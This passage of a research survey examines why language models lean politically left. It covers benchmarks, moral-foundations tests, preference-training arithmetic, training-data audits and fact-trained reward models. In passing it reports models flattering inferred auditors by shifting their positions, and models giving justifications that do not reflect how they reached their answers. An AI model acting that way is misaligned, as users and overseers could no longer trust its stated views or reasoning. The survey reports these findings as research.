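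The simpler explanation, which Asghari and Biały also raise, is that the philosophers' names and phrases like "less angles" lead the model to reproduce similar sentences about wealth or talent, with shapes substituted for people. They doubt that this could produce QwQ's more creative passages, but it fits QwQ's final answer on Nozick well. QwQ concluded that the world is just if "the initial acquisition of angle counts was just" and transfers are voluntary. This is Nozick's formula with "angle counts" in place of property, even though shapes get their angles at creation and can't trade them.

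The scenario also resembles Edwin Abbott's famous 1884 novella *Flatland*, in which the inhabitants are geometric shapes and those with the fewest sides rank lowest. The two small models that reversed the prompt's hierarchy produced one close to Abbott's. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since "fewer" often signals a disadvantage, but we would also expect it if the models had followed familiar text instead of the instructions.

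The experiment is good evidence against the idea that models only look up whole answers, but it can't show whether they use a network of concepts or a flexible set of sentence patterns. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes a test that could help. Researchers would invent groups called Orins, Belans and Taves, give each a size, an income and a level of health, and ask a model to choose a policy. They would then keep the numbers and substitute familiar racial or religious groups. If the choice changed, the model was responding to the labels. Another version would make the historically dominant group the poorest. A model that applied Rawls consistently would still favour whichever group was worst off.

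*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a simple linear calculation can detect moral concepts such as care and authority in a model's middle layers. This shows that those layers contain information about the concepts, but not that the model uses it when it answers a political question.

### Twenty scenarios with rising pressure

*PoliticsBench*, which placed seven models on the left overall and Grok near the centre, also examined the values models expressed as a situation developed. In one of its 20 scenarios, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime drops, but the character gets a warning for a minor offence. Finally, the police wrongly interrogate the character as a suspect. At each of the four stages, the model writes private thoughts and a public response. Afterwards it comments,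 out of character, on what it did.

Three language models rated the texts' commitment to a position from 0 to 5. The average rose from 3.08 for direct political questions to 4.47 during the role-play. Some increase was likely because the prompts asked what was "non-negotiable". Political scores shifted left by an average of only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last.

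The political score comes from ten traits, each rated from 0 to 20:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,(t_k-10)$$

Here $t_k$ is the rating for a trait and $w_k$ is its weight, which is positive for traits the researchers consider left-wing and negative for those they consider right-wing. Egalitarianism has a weight of 1.125 and tradition −1.125. Less obviously, "nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing (0.875) and "moral certainty" as right-wing (−1). An answer that weighs both sides carefully might get 18 for pragmatism, 6 for certainty and 10 for everything else. Its score would be 0.875 × 8 + (−1) × (−4) = 11, which is left of centre even though the answer contains no left-wing view.

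This probably helps explain why the judges gave a deliberately balanced text an average of 15.5. If that score is treated as neutral, most of the models lean left much less than they appear to. The same effect applies to Grok, for which the paper reports three different averages (−7.8, −17.8 and −22.7). Ratings for each trait are available only for the −17.8 average, and certainty alone contributes −7.9 of it, so some of Grok's apparent conservatism is confidence.

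The models' values didn't reliably predict their positions. DeepSeek had one of the most left-leaning scores but opposed a carbon tax. Claude opposed both a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. All eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. The models may have been inconsistent, or they may have weighed each case separately, but the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. Its makers also acknowledge that it can't fully separate a model's tendencies from those of the character the model is playing. Grok, for instance, described itself afterwards as having played "a privacy absolutist".

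### Care, fairness and the reasons models give

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) asked seven chat models to rank the five concerns of moral foundations theory. All seven put care first and fairness second, the two that liberals emphasize. The title is what Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory, replied when the researchers emailed him the result.

According to GPT-4o's explanation, its ranking followed "harm-reduction and rights-based reasoning", and purity came third because of its link with "self-regulation". This closely resembles the study's own description of purity, which lists self-discipline and self-improvement among the virtues. An answer like this shows knowledge of the theory, but it is weaker evidence that the model weighs actual cases that way.

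Neuman and colleagues attribute the lean to four overlapping causes. Much of the training text comes from urban, educated, Western writers who emphasize individual rights. Academic ethics relies on universal principles that fit the values of care and fairness. Raters reward inclusive answers that avoid harm, and safety training makes appeals to authority or purity seem risky. They conclude that the lean comes from "democratic, rights-focused discourse" rather than programmers' personal preferences.

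Rights-focused text is a plausible cause, but the study's results show it can't be the whole explanation. On 12 political scales, ChatGPT was 34% more liberal than its own estimate of a typical American, while Gemini had no measurable lean. Both had ranked care and fairness first, so that ranking alone doesn't produce a liberal score. The models' explanations also conflict, because they attribute opposite results to training text. Gemini's answers defended the existing social system more than it estimated the public would, and its explanation was that its training text was full of praise for American opportunity. DeepSeek's answers defended the system less than its estimate, and its explanation was that its training text was full of criticism. The researchers recognize that such explanations are after the fact.

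The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored −10 on Pew's ideology scale, the liberal extreme, but also scored 68 out of 72 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Despite its exposure to a great deal of text about rights, the model did not show a consistent liberal outlook on these questionnaires.

Concrete statements produced a different result from abstract rankings, in which models put care first. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave four models the statements that psychologists use with people, such as one about obeying a commanding officer despite disagreeing with him. The statements don't name the moral concerns behind them. On a six-point scale, the models' answers were closer to those of liberals on care and fairness, but closer to those of conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. The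 models agreed more strongly than people did with nearly everything, so part of this result may reflect a tendency to agree, as with some earlier questionnaires.

### Playing a partisan

A model that understands an ideology should be able to judge a text as the ideology's supporters would. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) had eight models decide whether 297 tweets about the 2020 American election were offensive. The models judged each tweet in four roles (far-right, moderate conservative, centrist and progressive) and in English, Polish and Russian.

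For each of the six pairs of roles, the researchers averaged the correlations between the two roles' judgments across languages. Their separation score is the variance of those six averages, multiplied by 1,000. The score is 90 if three pairs average 0.8 and the other three average 0.2, and zero if all six average 0.5.

| Model | Writes out its reasoning | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 100.0 |
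| o4-mini | Yes | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 1.4 |

When the two large reasoning models took far-right and progressive roles, the correlations between their judgments ranged from −0.37 to 0.01, while their judgments as moderate conservatives and centrists mostly agreed. DeepSeek-V3's judgments had correlations of at least 0.41 between every pair of roles. V3 is also very large, so size alone doesn't produce the separation.

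The score has a flaw, because a model that gave all four roles equally different judgments would also get zero. The comparison was also slightly uneven. The researchers ran the reasoning models five times per tweet and dropped the uncertain results, which tends to sharpen differences, but they kept every answer from the other models. A fairer test would compare Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. Still, the gap between 100 and 1.6 is so large that these details probably don't explain it.

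The models distinguished between the roles, but the researchers didn't test whether the judgments matched those of real partisans. They didn't use the human ratings that came with the tweets, and no partisans checked the models' judgments. The role descriptions also hinted at how to judge some tweets. According to the description of a moderate conservative, she might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive "even from the right". Reasoning may have helped the models follow such hints more than it helped them understand conservatism.

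Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared role-play with real people and found that the models portrayed liberals fairly well and conservatives badly. Adding a life story made the portrayals of conservatives less accurate. Given characters such as a Protestant hardware-store owner in Iowa, the models overstated conservatives' support for authority and purity by about 1.4 points on the six-point scale. GPT-3 had produced similar caricatures.

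### Why a skilled mimic can still have a default

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, seven open models took the Political Compass as 200,000 invented people. Most of the answers were left-libertarian when the descriptions had no added political label. Adding "right-authoritarian" moved every model in that direction, and moved the three largest by about five points on the economic axis and seven on the social one. The same models therefore had a left-leaning default and could take the opposite side on request. (Three of the four small models moved to the economic *right* when the label was "left-libertarian", perhaps because of the American sense of "libertarian".)

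These findings are compatible because a role prompt and an ordinary question test different things. As a simplification, suppose a model has only a liberal and a conservative way of answering, and uses the liberal one with probability $w$ when nobody assigns a role:

$$P(\text{yes})=w\,P(\text{yes}\mid\text{liberal})+(1-w)\,P(\text{yes}\mid\text{conservative})$$

If 90% of the liberal answers and 30% of the conservative ones favour a higher top tax rate, an even mixture favours it 60% of the time. If the liberal answers have a weight $w$ of 0.8, the figure is 78%. The model plays each role equally well under both mixtures, and only its default changes. In the study by Motoki and colleagues, ChatGPT's default answers matched those it gave as a Democrat, although it could also answer as a Republican.

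A model's default position also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports that six left-leaning models moved well to the right when the user was a conservative Republican, and that the models furthest left moved the most. *POW* (2025), which audited the range of positions that models will defend, found that most would not or could not argue for authoritarian views or for free markets combined with social liberalism. Most would argue for views further left than their default.

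### When stated reasons drive the answer

A model can give a principled reason for an answer it reached in some other way. Neuman points out that a model could recommend redistributing wealth in the same words whether it was applying Rawls, maximizing total welfare, repeating progressive policy writing, or following a learned preference for answers that sound fair. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also cites studies in which models' concrete judgments departed from their stated principles, and in which their justifications changed with the identity in the prompt.

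Reasoning that a model writes before choosing "disagree" could have caused that choice, but an explanation it writes afterward can't have. Researchers can test whether the earlier reasoning affected the answer by editing the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that policy should put the worst off first, and then supports a higher top tax rate. The researchers replace the sentence about the worst off with one saying that people are entitled to what they earn, and let the model continue. If its answers change on tax and inheritance but not on unrelated questions, the stated principle helped shape them. If it still supports the higher rate, the principle probably didn't affect its answer.

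Researchers could run a similar test on the model's internal numbers, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment. They would weaken whatever represents fairness and see whether the political answers change along with the reasons. Asghari and Biały plan to look for political concepts inside models, but the test would also require altering them.

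## What training on human preferences changes

A chat model can argue for either side on request, so something in its training must determine which side it favours when nobody asks for one. Base models usually score near the centre on political questionnaires, while the chat models built from them score on the left, which suggests that preference training causes the shift. Much of the disagreement about the cause arises because base models are also bad at answering questionnaires, and a model that answers at random would score near the centre too.

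### From paired answers to a chat model

Suppose raters choose between two answers to the prompt "Should the rich pay more tax?" Answer A favours raising the top tax rate, and answer B favours keeping it as it is.

The reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula. If the two answers score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

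$$P(A \text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's score ends up about 0.41 above B's.

The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the chat model from moving too far from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training in the standard version of the method aims for

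$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model wrote A and B equally often before this training, raters prefer A by 60–40, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The new odds are about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference among raters could become a near-uniform position in the model. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which has the same aim but adjusts the chat model directly from the pairs, without a reward model.

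The raters' preference doesn't have to be political. If the answers that favour a higher tax rate also happen to be clearer or kinder, raters will choose them for that reason, and the model may learn the position along with the tone. (Some reward models trained only to favour true statements also lean left, which is a separate puzzle.)

### Where politics can enter

The example answers a model learns to imitate before preference training may already have a slant. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado suggests that a lean could have spread from ChatGPT this way, because some developers trained their models on its output. He doubts this explains the whole pattern, since it would be surprising if all 24 chat models he tested had learned from ChatGPT.

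The choice of raters could matter too. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, point out that the people who rated answers for InstructGPT were mostly young and college-educated, and that almost none were 65 or older. For most other models, outsiders can't check the raters' demographics. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), public preference data rarely includes them.

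In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of raters' politics. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers' emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did. They then trained separate copies of seven models, some on liberals' ratings and others on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. The copies trained on liberals' ratings improved 5 percentage points more on emotional awareness.

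This is evidence that the raters' politics can change a model, but the researchers didn't measure whether its political positions changed. Each person rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so liberals and conservatives didn't necessarily rate the same ones. Raters on each side also often disagreed with one another. On toxicity, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

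Raters also follow instructions. A rule to prefer inoffensive answers could lead them to mark down some conservative arguments about immigration or gender, even though the rule sounds neutral. Rozado thinks such instructions, or the cultural norms that raters take for granted, could produce a lean that no company intended.

Finally, a developer can write down principles and have a language model judge answers by them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria that a model can score separately. Arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones are separate criteria, so the scores distinguish an answer that develops both from one that develops neither. But someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and a balanced constitution doesn't guarantee balanced weights.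 Gaebler and colleagues estimated their starting weights from rankings made by the models they were about to train, which could carry over any slant those models already had.

### Whose survey answers the models match

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model assigned to every option, then compared these distributions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

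Their measure takes account of the order of the options, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". It counts how far answers would have to move, one option at a time, to turn one distribution into the other. Here is an invented question on how much higher taxes on the rich would reduce inequality:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Match with liberals | Match with conservatives |
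|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Conservatives | 15% | 25% | 30% | 30% | – | – |
| Model with a firm view | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Model with no view | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.92 |

To turn the liberals' answers into those of the model with a firm view, 30% of respondents must move from "a fair amount" to "a great deal", 20% from "not much" to "a fair amount", and 10% from "not at all" to "not much". That is an average of 0.6 steps per person. The largest possible distance with four options is 3 steps, so the match is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. Santurkar and colleagues average this figure over all the questions.

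A model that favors no answer can look conservative, as in the moral survey of GPT-3, here because the conservatives are more evenly divided. It also matches *both* groups better than the model that favors one answer.

The table gives some of the scores. Davinci is a base model, and the three "text" models had further training on human feedback. J1-grande-v2-beta is AI21's tuned version of j1-grande.

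| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
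| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

The base models best match the views of moderates and people on low incomes. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes them as tending towards the views of less educated, lower-income or conservative people. OpenAI's two later models best match liberals and people on high incomes, and match well-educated people better than less educated ones. AI21's tuned model changed much less.

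However, text-davinci-003 matched liberals less closely than davinci did (0.721 against 0.774), and it stood out as liberal only because it matched conservatives even less closely. This is probably because it typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real Democrats are more divided. We would expect this kind of exaggeration from the arithmetic of preference training. On religion, the model's answers matched conservatives best.

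The base models' results are also hard to interpret. Ada, OpenAI's smallest base model, matched every ideological and income group better than the other eight models did. This is probably because its answers were close to evenly spread, not because such a weak model understood Americans best. If low-income Americans are also more evenly divided than rich ones, some of the base models' resemblance to them may reflect a lack of any view.

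OpenAI also built the two later models on a newer base model, trained partly on computer code, so davinci doesn't show what they were like before tuning. Text-davinci-001 is more closely related to davinci, and it matches liberals only slightly better than conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups the tuned models match resemble InstructGPT's raters, but they don't conclude that the raters caused the match, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

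Elle's results complicate the idea that the left lean comes from raters. She applied the same measure to seven open reward models, converting their scores for each survey option into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly matched groups with more extreme political views. If liberal raters' opinions passed straight into the reward model, we would expect something closer to the opposite. But these models learned from different data than OpenAI's, and nearly equal scores for every option would again favour whichever group is most evenly divided. Reward models can still pass on a slant. Gaebler and colleagues found that ordinary ones largely reproduced a gender bias in the preferences they learned from.

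In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used questions written by language models to measure how models' stated views changed with more preference training. Santurkar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models trained on human feedback often lean left, with strong views on subjects such as gun rights. Tracking one model as its training increases is a better design than comparing two products, but it still can't distinguish a change in the model's politics from a growing tendency to give firm answers of any kind.

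### Centrist views or random answers

In a 2024 study that also measured noise in the results, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, for 2,640 tests in all. On the Political Compass, the chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social one. Most of the other tests also placed them on the left, although the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre on nearly every test.

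The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of an imaginary model that picked its answers at random. About 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. When Rozado checked the valid replies by hand, he agreed with his automatic classifier on 93% of the chat models' answers but only 56% of the base models'.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share $q$ of a model's answers is random and random answers average zero, then

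$$\text{measured lean}=(1-q)\times\text{lean of the other answers}$$

Suppose 80% of a base model's answers are random, averaging 0, and the rest average −5. Its score is −1, which looks nearly centrist. If the developer then trains it to follow instructions, using examples about cooking and spreadsheets, until only 5% of its answers are random, the score becomes −4.75. This training would seem to have created a strong left tilt, although it contained no politics.

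Rozado raises the possibility that the models' political preferences might come from the pretraining text and show up only after fine-tuning, "even if the fine-tuning process itself is politically neutral". He calls the base-model results suggestive but inconclusive.

His classifier's errors probably can't explain everything. Its chance-corrected agreement with him on base models was 0.41. If we take that as the share of answers that carried any information, a lean of −3.7 would shrink to about −1.5, not to zero. But a base model may also write a clear "I agree" more or less at random, which no classifier can correct for.

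Later studies tried to reduce the noise. Faulborn and colleagues found that the tuned versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral models were further left than their base versions, which scored around zero. However, the base models' results were much less certain and leaned left or right depending on the prompt. The smallest Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when told "Please respond".

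Aldahoul and colleagues gave American survey questions to base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On the 2022 questions, tuning moved Qwen left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0, on a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to 5 (strongly Republican). All three tuned models scored near the average strong Democrat. Llama moved least because its base version already scored between weak and strong Democrats. The researchers conclude that later training introduces the leftward tilt or greatly amplifies it.

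They also asked every question twice, once with "Support" first and once with "Oppose" first. Mistral Nemo's base version always chose whichever option came first, so they left it out. The other three mostly gave the same answer in both orders. That rules out a preference for the first option, but not a habit of agreeing with everything, which may have distorted earlier tests. Such a habit could explain why the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers.

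Other methods suggest that base models lean slightly left. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado found a very mild left lean in base models on all three of his free-text measures, but not on orientation tests. He suggests that incoherent answers to the tests may explain the difference. Counting party phrases has its own problems, but it doesn't require a model to understand a question.

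Further training can shift a model's political leaning a long way, whatever its starting point. For the 2024 study, Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages from left-leaning magazines, books and artificial answers, and another on about 32,000 right-leaning passages. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT shifted left and right on his tests, as intended. He trained a third model, DepolarizingGPT, on text meant to combine both sides' views, and it scored closer to the centre. Its score came from consistently moderate answers, while the base models' scores came from left and right answers that cancelled out.

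Extra training on partisan news and Reddit posts had already shifted the political leanings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. None of this shows that any company gave its models a political position on purpose, and Rozado warns against reading his results that way.

### The tilt in the training text

The rival explanation is that the left lean is already in the pre-training text, and later training only makes it easier to see. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by examining the training data of three open models. They took large samples of English documents, excluding code and mathematics collections, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

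| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main text prediction | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final part of text prediction | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, text prediction | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, text prediction | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, first later stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
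| Preference data | OLMo 3, second later stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every collection had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in tests against human labels. In three of the collections, the researchers could also count news articles by outlet alone, and articles from left-leaning outlets outnumbered those from right-leaning ones.

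These figures partly support both explanations. About 64% of the political documents in Dolma 3, the original text, lean left. The later data is less political overall, but more of its political content leans left, at 86% for the instruction examples and 82% for the preference data. Some of this stronger lean could come from other chat models, since GPT-4.1 judged many of OLMo 3's preference pairs. The figure for preference data is also hard to interpret, because the model learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which a single count doesn't show.

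Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in six versions that included a negation and a political opposite, and collected 2,160 answers to each. Even before later training, OLMo 3 took a clear position on six of eight policy issues. Its later versions took positions in the same direction and differed only in strength.

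This evidence for a lean in a base model is stronger than the evidence against one from a single score near zero, but it comes from one model family. Pythia's answers slightly favoured restrictions on migration, though many were invalid.

Across the eight issues, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. But the four collections of original text also correlate with one another at 0.96, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match the text used for Falcon 2 nearly as well as its own. The correlation therefore can't show which text a model got its positions from. Any other influence that favours welfare spending and environmental protection would produce the same pattern, and the researchers say the result doesn't establish a cause.

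Ceron's and Aldahoul's findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Text prediction could give a model a weak and inconsistent left lean, which later training could make stronger and more consistent. It is unclear whether the later training adds political content of its own or mainly removes noise. OLMo 3's instruction examples lean much further left than its original text, so it seems likely that later training added some political content, at least for that model.

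### Narrow examples with wide effects

The later examples don't have to mention politics to change a model's political answers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 questions and answers about a narrow subject. The economics answers used dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. A language model then scored the copies' answers about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, positive numbers are shifts to the left.

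| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning answers | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning answers | 200 | 0.168 |
| Business and finance, right-leaning answers | 62 | −0.135 |
| Business and finance, left-leaning answers | 62 | 0.131 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | 0.152 |

The workplace examples are the most relevant to chat models. They give ordinary advice about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts in the style of a human-resources consultant, and they tend to treat individual problems as structural. Fifty of them moved the model almost as far left as 200 left-leaning answers about economics. Even a preference for country music over pop and hip-hop moved the model to the right.

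Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalization. They suspect that the model infers what sort of person would give such answers, then answers other questions as that person would. But some of the effect looks like simple word association, because models trained on right-leaning economics also chose "right" over "left" more often when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road.

Showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects. So the shift on other subjects came mainly from training.

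In this way, a company could produce a left tilt without intending to. Its example answers might include a lot of careful advice on harassment, mental health and inclusive language, and the model might connect that tone with left-wing positions on tax. Nobody has shown that this happened to any commercial model. The experiment also used far more concentrated data than a real chat model would get. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one kept a clear shift in only two of ten categories. On Santurkar's survey questions, the effects were small even without mixing. GPT-4.1 was also already a chat model, and the experiment trained it to imitate answers rather than to learn from preferences between them.

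### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Gaebler and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the reward. For Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, they used a reward formula to choose the best of several candidate answers to each prompt, then trained each model to imitate the chosen answers. Between versions, they kept the prompts, candidates and training procedure the same and changed only the reward, raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount.

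All three models moved to the right as the political weights in the reward changed, even on political topics left out of the training. The range of their positions was comparable to the differences among existing models, and sometimes larger. Nothing else changed, so the reward must have caused the shift. But the researchers chose those weights deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show why ordinary preference training should favour the left. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-OSS further after pretraining, so the results for that model don't show what would happen to a base model.

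To separate the text from the preferences, researchers would need to vary both. They could train one base model on ordinary web text and another of the same design and size on text with equal amounts of left- and right-leaning material. They would then give copies of each the same later training, except for the raters. If only one of the two influences mattered, the results should look like this:

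| Original text | Later training | If only the text matters | If only the raters matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Instructions with no political content | Left | Centre |
| Balanced | Instructions with no political content | Centre | Centre |
| Ordinary | Politically balanced raters | Left | Centre |
| Balanced | Mostly liberal raters | Centre | Left |

The first row tests Rozado's suggestion. If learning to follow instructions with no political content is enough to produce the usual left tilt, then the later training revealed the tilt rather than creating it. A left tilt in the second row would count against both explanations and could point to something like the associations Graham and colleagues found.

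The two groups of raters would have to judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, which Ali and colleagues' design didn't ensure. The researchers could then train another set of copies on judgments from the same raters under different instructions. They would test the models on every statement and its opposite, and report how often each model contradicted itself, so as not to mistake random answers for moderate ones. They would also need several training runs of each version, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

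Training new base models is expensive, but researchers could run a cheaper version of the test on OLMo 3, whose developers have published its data and intermediate versions. They could use politically balanced text to repeat only the final part of the text-prediction training, which took about 10% of the computation. If the tilt stayed the same, the earlier training could still be responsible.

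## Whether rewarding truth and harmlessness produces a left tilt

Developers also train chat models to be truthful and avoid harm. Some researchers suspect that these aims produce a left tilt whatever the politics of the raters or the training text. The main experimental evidence concerns truth, while the argument about harm is mostly philosophical.

### Reward models that learned only facts

Ordinary preference data combines helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so any of the three could produce a tilt. To isolate truthfulness, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used four collections of facts to train reward models, which score answers, to prefer true statements to false ones (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024).

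| Collection | Subject | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | School science | Velocity is the slope of a graph of position against time | Trajectory is the slope of such a graph |
| FEVER | People and things in Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt is "incapable" of taking part in sport |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows your reflection | Saying it summons Bloody Mary |
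| Generated facts | General knowledge, written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

The researchers trained each of three Pythia base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, five times on each collection. For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that paid family leave "should be mandated by law to support working parents", and the right-leaning one was that it "should be voluntary and determined by employers".

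Suppose a reward model scores "The rich should pay a higher top tax rate" at 0.40 and "The rich should pay a lower top tax rate" at 0.28. The reward gap, right minus left, is −0.12, which is negative because the left-leaning statement scored higher. Under the usual formula for reward models, this gap corresponds to preferring the left-leaning statement 53% of the time.

Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap usually grew with size. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also scored left-leaning statements higher. The largest had the biggest gap, but the three also differed in their training data. Size may matter less in chat models, since Faulborn and colleagues found no large effect of size among the open ones they tested.

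Fulay and colleagues also estimated how the gap varied by topic. The table shows each topic's estimate added to their baseline figure. Every reward model has its own scale, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

| Topic | Gap, trained on facts | Gap, trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
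| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Healthcare | 0.02 | −0.54 |
| Taxation | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Death penalty | 0.15 | −0.48 |

The left tilt from facts alone is small. Averaged over all 15 topics in the study, the gap is about −0.04, equivalent to preferring the left-leaning statement 51% of the time, compared with 56% for labour unions. These figures pool all three model sizes, so the largest model's tilt is probably stronger. On taxation, both kinds of reward model slightly favoured right-leaning statements.

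### Why true statements might favour the left

Perhaps the facts favour one political side. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* cites research suggesting that high-profile falsehoods in the United States more often benefit conservatives. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a study in which over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. A base model trained on such articles and their corrections might associate right-wing wording with falsehood.

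But most of the political statements are about what the government *should* do, and are neither true nor false. Some contain factual claims, such as that a universal basic income discourages work. The fact-trained models lean more than three times as far on labour unions as on climate change. If factual claims explained the tilt, we would expect these models to lean furthest on climate change, where the scientific evidence is so one-sided. The researchers list climate among the topics with the strongest bias, but that holds only for the models trained on human preferences.

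The researchers' controls most clearly rule out political content in the factual data as an explanation for the left tilt. They searched the datasets for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others touched on politics, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed these examples before training the models.

The reward models could also have responded to style. False statements in FEVER often contain words such as "only" and "incapable", and right-leaning statements would score lower if they used such words more often. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar tilt on the generated facts, so style may explain the result there. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relation to the reward models' results, so simple word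 cues are unlikely to explain the tilt in general.

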